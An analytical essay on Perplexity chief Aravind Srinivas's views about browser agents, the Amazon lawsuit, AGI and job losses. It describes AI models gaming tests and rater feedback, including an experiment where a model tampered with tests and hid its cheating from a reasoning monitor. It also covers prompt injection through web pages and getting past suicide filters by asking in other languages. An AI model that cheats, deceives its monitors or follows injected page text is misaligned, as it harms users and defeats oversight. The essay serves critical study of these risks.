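This is a good argument that a browser is a convenient place for an agent, but not that it is the only place. Heath raised the alternative of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a language model exchange data and commands directly with outside services. Srinivas said he wasn't "extremely bearish" on it but didn't want to wait for it to mature. He thought passing login credentials between the user's computer and MCP servers was much riskier than leaving them in the browser. An MCP connection also depends on the quality of the server at the other end, and the agent still has to work out what information to look for and what to do next. Web pages,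 by contrast, already work for humans, and reasoning models had become fairly good at reading a page's structure and choosing an action.

The last point applies to browsers too, because the model still has to work out what to do next. In the end, Srinivas sensibly said Perplexity would use whichever method proved fast, reliable and cheap. Seven months after he called the browser the only way to build agents, the company launched Computer, which works in the cloud and, according to Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (2026), combines several agents with tools and app connectors.

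### A recruiter's week in one prompt

The recruiting task that Srinivas thought might be worth $20 is also his clearest test of what an agent should be able to do. In the full version he gave Heath, the agent would:

1. find every engineer who studied at Stanford and has ever worked at Anthropic, including those who have left;
2. put them all in a Google Sheet with their LinkedIn addresses;
3. look up their email addresses on ZoomInfo, a database of business contacts;
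4. draft a personal message inviting each one for coffee;
5. follow up, and record in the sheet who has replied;
6. check the user's calendar, resolve conflicts and book the meetings;
7. send the user a briefing before each one.

Comet couldn't yet combine even the first four, so the user still had to be "the orchestrator stitching them together". Srinivas was "pretty sure" Comet would be able to do this itself within six months to a year.

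Joining the steps is hard because errors multiply. If each of the seven steps works 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain works only about 70% of the time. Several of the steps also repeat for every person on the list. In the first step, the user can't easily see who is missing. When Heath asked Comet for everyone at Meta who followed him on X, it gave him one name, though he knew there were many more. It also got only partway through booking a flight, and it said it couldn't find his last interview with Srinivas while showing a link to it. Srinivas replied that the uses Perplexity advertised should mostly work, and that the rest would work within months.

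His forecast, made in July 2025, covers January to July 2026. Perplexity released Computer near the start of that period, using models about a generation later than the ones he was waiting for, and offered it for jobs lasting hours or even months. Srinivas told Goldman that his staff used it to debug code, analyse metrics and produce marketing material, often by messaging it on a phone or in Slack, and that he finally felt he had "a swarm of agents" at his disposal. This is roughly the delegation he predicted, roughly when he predicted it, though in a different product from the one he was discussing. But none of his examples is the recruiting task, where the hard part was compiling a complete list, so his forecast about that task remains unproven.

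### Pages that mislead an agent

A language model receives both the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, so a page's author can write text that the model may mistake for an instruction. Labenz's 2023 question about hidden text, which Srinivas never answered, was about an answer engine, where the usual harm is a bad answer. An agent with access to someone's email and shopping accounts could be tricked into sending a message or buying something.

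Srinivas's main reply in 2025 was that users can supervise the agent. He told Heath that Comet is "not like a black box", that users can see what the agent is doing and stop it when it goes wrong, and that it can ask for permission before it acts. This would help with a short task on the page in front of the user. But he also said that an agent shouldn't need permission for a lot of things, and he looked forward to people starting several jobs in the background while "chilling and scrolling through X". Those users wouldn't be watching the agent, so supervision is weakest as a safeguard for the long, unattended jobs that he most wanted to sell.

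He also said that with a browser "everything can live on the client side", meaning on the user's own computer, although the strongest models run on servers. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since explained that Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). A screenshot of a shopping page can easily include a name, an address or a recent order, so a good deal of the information behind a user's logins leaves the computer even if the logins themselves stay there.

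By February 2026 he was making a nearly opposite case. He told Goldman that Computer was safer than OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, because Computer ran remotely in a locked-down environment. People usually run OpenClaw on their own computers, where it can get at their settings, passwords and much else, and Srinivas likened this to malware. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since an agent inside a browser can reach much less than one with access to a whole computer. But in 2025 he had warned Heath about agents that recreate a user's apps on a server, and Computer's connectors raise a similar worry about who holds access to the accounts. Isolation protects the files on a laptop but not an email account that the user has connected to the agent, because a misdirected agent can send a damaging email from a locked-down environment as easily as from anywhere else.

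### Amazon's lawsuit

Srinivas's plan also depends on websites giving agents access. In October 2023, he told The Cognitive Revolution that companies would wall off their platforms, and that Amazon might build its own shopping assistant and stop needing Google. He said Perplexity would therefore stick to research and knowledge and leave shopping to retailers. Less than two years later, he was using Amazon orders as his example of what Comet could do.

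Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter in November 2025 and sued it the same month in federal court in California (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon complained that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and created privacy risks. Amazon also says that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents and then resumed it with Comet's agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. If that is true, it fits poorly with Srinivas's emphasis on transparency, though he had promised it only to users. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

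A district judge barred Comet from Amazon's store in early 2026. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order in March, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports, and threw it out on August 4. The main question was whether Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The judges thought it probably had not, because the customer "accesses" Amazon, using Comet as a tool. Srinivas had made a similar point to Heath a year earlier, when he said the agent reached websites in "the literal same way" as the user. Civil-liberties groups had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

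Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" in a filing covered by Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Comet can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for now, while the lawsuit returns to the district court.

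The ruling is a victory for Perplexity and the first by a federal appeals court on how the hacking law applies to agents, but it doesn't require Amazon to accommodate Comet. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that it is also tied to the facts of the case. Comet works inside the customer's browser on a task the customer has just given it, whereas Computer works on remote machines, possibly for months, so a court might find it harder to say that the customer is the one visiting the online shop.

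## AGI, jobs and the risk of misaligned AI

An agent that can do a recruiter's job is close to what Srinivas means by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. His fullest discussion of AGI is still a March 2023 interview with Nathan Labenz, who asked what would count as AGI, when it would come and whether it might be dangerous.

### Two tests for AGI

Labenz started with a definition from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. To count as a "weak" AGI there, a single system has to:

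- pass the Turing test, by convincing people in conversation that it is human;
- get 90% on Winograd challenges, puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, the American university admissions test, working from images of the pages;
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

Labenz thought the first three were done or nearly done. The game was the hard one, and Srinivas was a good person to ask about it because he had worked on the Decision Transformer, a simplified form of reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, using a lot of specialised mathematics. The Decision Transformer drops most of that mathematics. Researchers train a transformer on many records of past play and the rewards earned, then have it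 generate the moves that would go with a high reward.

Copying recorded play works if the records include some good play. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, so a beginner's records contain very little worth copying. Srinivas said exploration was the main difficulty, and suggested that a model that also understood language could use it to guide that exploration. Metaculus forecasters expected a weak AGI in about five years. Srinivas told The Cognitive Revolution that he leaned towards "under five, maybe two to three years."

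The estimate of two to three years ran out in March 2026, and the five years end in March 2028. The easier parts went much as Labenz expected. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported SAT scores around the 90th percentile. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in short text chats picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Progress on the game is harder to judge because the laboratories have largely moved on to other benchmarks. Nobody can say whether "two to three years" was right without a published test of one system on all four parts, but "under five" still looks reasonable.

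Srinivas thought the test was arbitrary and "too much of an academic way of thinking". He cared more about economically valuable work, and pointed out that people were already using language models for marketing, sales, programming and data labelling. "That is AGI in some sense to me", he said. He gave OpenAI's definition as all economically valuable remote work, but its charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

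Srinivas didn't say whether an AI must do some, most or all remote work to count as AGI. If doing some valuable work is enough, AGI already existed in March 2023, and the test is too easy to be interesting. A model that writes advertising copy and labels data would fall far short if the test requires all remote work.

He also said that a company might now hire three programmers instead of ten. Labenz replied that AI takes over tasks rather than whole jobs, so companies reorganise the work instead of replacing individual workers with machines. If Labenz is right, a company could cut its programmers from ten to three using a system that can't do any one programmer's whole job, so falling employment would be poor evidence that AGI had arrived.

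### Winning the rating

Labenz then asked whether the pursuit of AGI worried him. The version of the worry that Labenz found most credible was about deception, and it goes like this:

1. Developers train models on human feedback, so answers that people rate highly become more likely.
2. Human raters make mistakes, and research on biases shows that many of these mistakes are predictable.
3. A capable model may learn to give whichever answer earns the highest rating, even if it is false or bad for the user.
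4. Researchers can't yet see inside a model well enough to detect this.

He concluded that developers could lose control of their own systems, though he was very unsure how bad that would be. Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two answers about whether two medicines are safe together, one correct but full of qualifications and the other wrong but fluent and confident. If raters often prefer the second, training rewards the model for sounding right, and its scores go up as if it were improving, even if nobody has bad intentions.

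Srinivas replied by pointing to constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. He expected people to agree on a broad set of principles, "like a constitution for LLMs", that everyone would follow and language models would apply. Humans would design the system and do less and less of the rating. He said he was therefore "not too worried".

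His reply mostly deals with the first two premises. Anyone can read written principles and argue with them, and a model can apply them to a million answers without fatigue. But the third premise still holds, because training still rewards the model for a good rating, even if the rating comes from an AI. Anthropic's original method also relied less on AI feedback than Srinivas suggested, because AI judged whether answers were harmful but people still rated how helpful they were.

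Labenz had worked in finance before the 2008 crisis, and constitutional AI reminded him of mortgage-backed securities. People in finance had assured everyone that the risk was dispersed, and they were badly wrong. Labenz worried that "we're moving very quickly to delegate AI safety to AI", with blind spots that nobody had identified.

The comparison is better than Labenz seemed to think when he apologised for it. Pooling mortgages reduces risk if borrowers default independently, but much less if they all default together. Combining raters' judgments works the same way. If three people each misjudge 10% of answers, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the three raters are copies of one model and make the same errors, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. A model that rates another model with similar training may well share its mistakes. Labenz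 went straight on to ask which AI tools Srinivas used, so Srinivas never answered this point.

Later evidence mostly supports Labenz. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users too much, and said a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. That August Srinivas himself listed excessive flattery among the faults of chatbots, in Bankless' *Perplexity CEO’s All-In Gamble to Take Down Google* (2025). But flattery is a mild case, and someone who shared his 2023 view could say it is a reason to use fewer human ratings.

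An experiment with an AI rater is more worrying. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by tampering with the tests. A second model read its written reasoning and penalised any plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the first model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. This was a deliberate test of one kind of AI feedback, not constitutional AI itself, but the model did learn to satisfy the rater while still cheating.

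### Altman and the right to decide

Labenz also asked Srinivas on The Cognitive Revolution whether he trusted OpenAI to make the high-stakes decisions on the way to AGI. Srinivas did, saying that OpenAI had earned the most credit of any organisation through its record of progress and that Sam Altman was "probably the best CEO in the world right now to do these things". He had read that Altman had a stake only in OpenAI's nonprofit, not its for-profit arm, and took this as a sign that Altman's incentives were good.

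Nobody can own a stake in a nonprofit, but Srinivas's point was that Altman didn't stand to get rich from OpenAI's shares. That's fair as far as money goes, but it leaves out other motives, such as power or winning a race. Eight months later OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and then reinstated him within days. The argument about shares doesn't address that complaint. Srinivas was also hardly neutral, since he had worked at OpenAI and his company depended on its models.

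He thought that critics also had to earn a say. "Whoever is concerned about it should earn the right to control it too", he said. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who he said couldn't expect to decide anything by complaining and so was starting his own lab.

This is probably an accurate description of who has influence, but it's a bad rule for who should have it. Lacking a data centre doesn't make someone's warning about deceptive models less likely to be true, and most of the people AGI would affect will never run a laboratory. Under this rule, anyone who thinks AGI is dangerous would have to build it to gain influence, which would add another competitor to the race they are worried about. Labenz had asked in the same question whether governments should get involved, but Srinivas didn't address that part.

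### Dangerous questions

Srinivas was more practical about the harm his own product could do. Labenz said that people testing chatbots for weaknesses often ask how to make methamphetamine, and asked whether Perplexity should answer. Srinivas replied, "You tell me". He then asked whether the world's most trusted information service should withhold a true answer and said "maybe", but he did not say what Perplexity would do.

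Srinivas said that Perplexity blocked questions about methods of suicide, but admitted that someone could get around the block by asking in another language or an invented one. His rule was to stop the most obvious misuses and accept that people who set out to break the product would find gaps, which the company could fix over time. Perplexity used query classifiers, safety filters and its own list of test questions. He hoped that all companies would eventually adopt common standards.

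This order of priorities is sensible for suicide, because a person in distress will probably ask in plain words and a simple block may work. It works less well for someone who wants to hurt other people, because they have a reason to try again in other languages. The safeguard is therefore weakest against the users who most need to be stopped. These gaps matter more now that Perplexity also sells agents.

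### From weekends to mini businesses

When Labenz asked about his hopes and fears for the rest of the decade, Srinivas said he hoped AI would take over tedious work until every day felt "like a weekend". He feared income inequality, at least in the short term. Perplexity had seven or eight people and didn't need to hire a marketer or many engineers, because its staff used AI tools. He expected other companies to shrink similarly and keep only engineers who could do what AI couldn't. Everyone else would have to find ways to be useful "until everybody is not useful", after which there could be a basic income.

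Earlier in the same interview, he had said that people "just keep complaining about wealth inequalities" when technology makes everyone more equal. His evidence was that anyone who can afford an iPhone has the same phone as Musk. This is true of phones, but cheap technology doesn't replace a lost salary. By the end of the interview, he was worried about wealth inequality himself.

Srinivas was still worried in March 2025, when he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that "the dystopian part" was a lot of labour displacement in the short term (Brown, 2025, *AI Shakeup, Layoffs & India's Billion-Dollar Bet*).

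That August he was more relaxed, telling Bankless that people have more free time than they admit and that boring work expands to fill it, so that a 15-minute task takes two hours. He had no objection to a working week of two or three days, and said the five-day week was a product of industrialisation and Henry Ford's factories. But he expected cognitive decline in anyone who stayed idle. He didn't say whether people would still get five days' pay for two days' work.

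In September Marina Mogilko, the host of the podcast Silicon Valley Girl, told Srinivas that Perplexity had advised her to fire her financial adviser. Srinivas says in the transcript (The Singju Post, 2025) that an adviser who only picks stocks won't be smarter than Perplexity, and that an estate agent who only forwards public listings is useless. He says advisers could still earn their fees by getting clients into private equity or hedge funds, and agents by finding houses that aren't on the open market. He thinks customers should demand more work from both or end the contract.

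This is good advice for a customer. Mogilko then pointed out that entry-level jobs seemed to be disappearing, and Srinivas answered that people need to "push further". But a new adviser has no contacts at a hedge fund, and people usually make them over years of doing the simpler work that Srinivas expects software to do.

By March 2026 Srinivas was arguing against alarm over AI job losses. "The reality is most people don't enjoy their jobs", he said on the All-In podcast, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Perplexity CEO says AI layoffs aren’t so bad*. He said people who lost those jobs could use AI tools to start a "mini business", and he called this a "glorious future" even with some temporary displacement. *Perplexity CEO Faces Backlash Over ‘Glorious Future’ Remark on AI Job Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the remarks drew criticism online.

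As in 2023, Srinivas expected AI to put people out of work for a time, but he now thought the benefits justified this, and he proposed entrepreneurship instead of basic income as the remedy. Perplexity also had more to gain from this optimistic view, since he said on the same podcast that it would try to help businesses "run as autonomously as possible".

Many people who dislike their jobs still need the wages, so his first claim is weak. His claim about small businesses is more interesting. Rogelberg describes TurboAI, a study tool that two students started with less than $300 and that now earns $1 million a month with 13 employees. One of the founders says it would have needed more than 100 a few years ago. The founders have succeeded, but it would take nearly eight companies of that size to employ 100 people, and most new businesses don't earn $1 million a month.

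The displacement may be smaller than either Srinivas or his critics assume. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, counted more than 101,000 AI-linked job losses in the United States from February 2025 to March 2026. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, told clients that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale and were blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

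### Curiosity as the human share

Srinivas thinks that if AI does most of the work, asking questions will be left to people. In a talk at Stanford in June 2025, published by McDowell (2025), he called learning "almost like a moral duty" and said knowledge is a better measure of progress than wealth, because wealth stops motivating people at some point and knowledge has no end. Two months later, he told Bankless that curiosity is the human trait that will matter even more in the age of AI. Even with every modern scientific tool, he said, Einstein would still have had to ask what happens at the speed of light.

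Mattoo's (2025) email interview with Srinivas has a similar idea as its headline, *We will always have a question AI can't answer*. Srinivas went further in Storyboard18's *AI can solve problems but humans decide what matters, says Perplexity CEO* (2026), saying that current models lack curiosity by design.

However, his own product already suggests questions. He told Bankless with some enthusiasm that AI was "actually suggesting you more questions to ask" and leading people down rabbit holes. A model can evidently propose a question without being curious the way people are. He may mean that people should choose which questions matter, which is a reasonable view about who should be in charge. But it doesn't show that models will stay bad at choosing, and he said in the same interview that nobody really knows what the world will look like in five years.

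### Aliens and misaligned AGI

In July 2026 Srinivas and the podcaster Joe Rogan discussed the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of aliens when the universe has so many planets. He suggested a possible answer, that nearly all advanced civilisations meet with some disaster or "build some misaligned AGI and then AGI wipes them out."

Srinivas was speculating about what might have happened to aliens, not changing his forecast. He gave no date or probability for humans, and he mentioned an unspecified calamity as the alternative to misaligned AGI. The AI Corner's *Perplexity's Founder Found AGI Risk in a 2,000-Year-Old Epic* reads far too much into the remark when it presents this as a founder naming misaligned AGI as "a leading extinction candidate" and compares it with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

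The theory that AGI destroys civilisations is also a weak explanation for the silence, because it doesn't explain why nobody has seen any of the AGIs. An AGI capable of wiping out its makers would presumably survive them, and might spread across space and be easier to notice than they were.

The remark also doesn't contradict what Srinivas said in 2023. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he didn't think one specific scenario was likely, in which corrupt humans try to seize control of AI and end up creating a misaligned AGI that takes over the world. Labenz had asked about a different scenario, in which honest developers train a model on flawed ratings. Srinivas said he wasn't too worried about that, but he didn't estimate how likely it was.

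Few interviewers have pressed him on it since. Neither AGI nor safety came up in Mogilko's interview. The Bankless hosts talked to him for over an hour in August 2025 without asking about misaligned AI or how a user would find out that an agent was lying. They did ask whether people's minds would become passive once agents did everything. Srinivas answered that an agent you trust and that is smarter than you is like a brilliant employee, and asked why you would "even need to micromanage them anymore".
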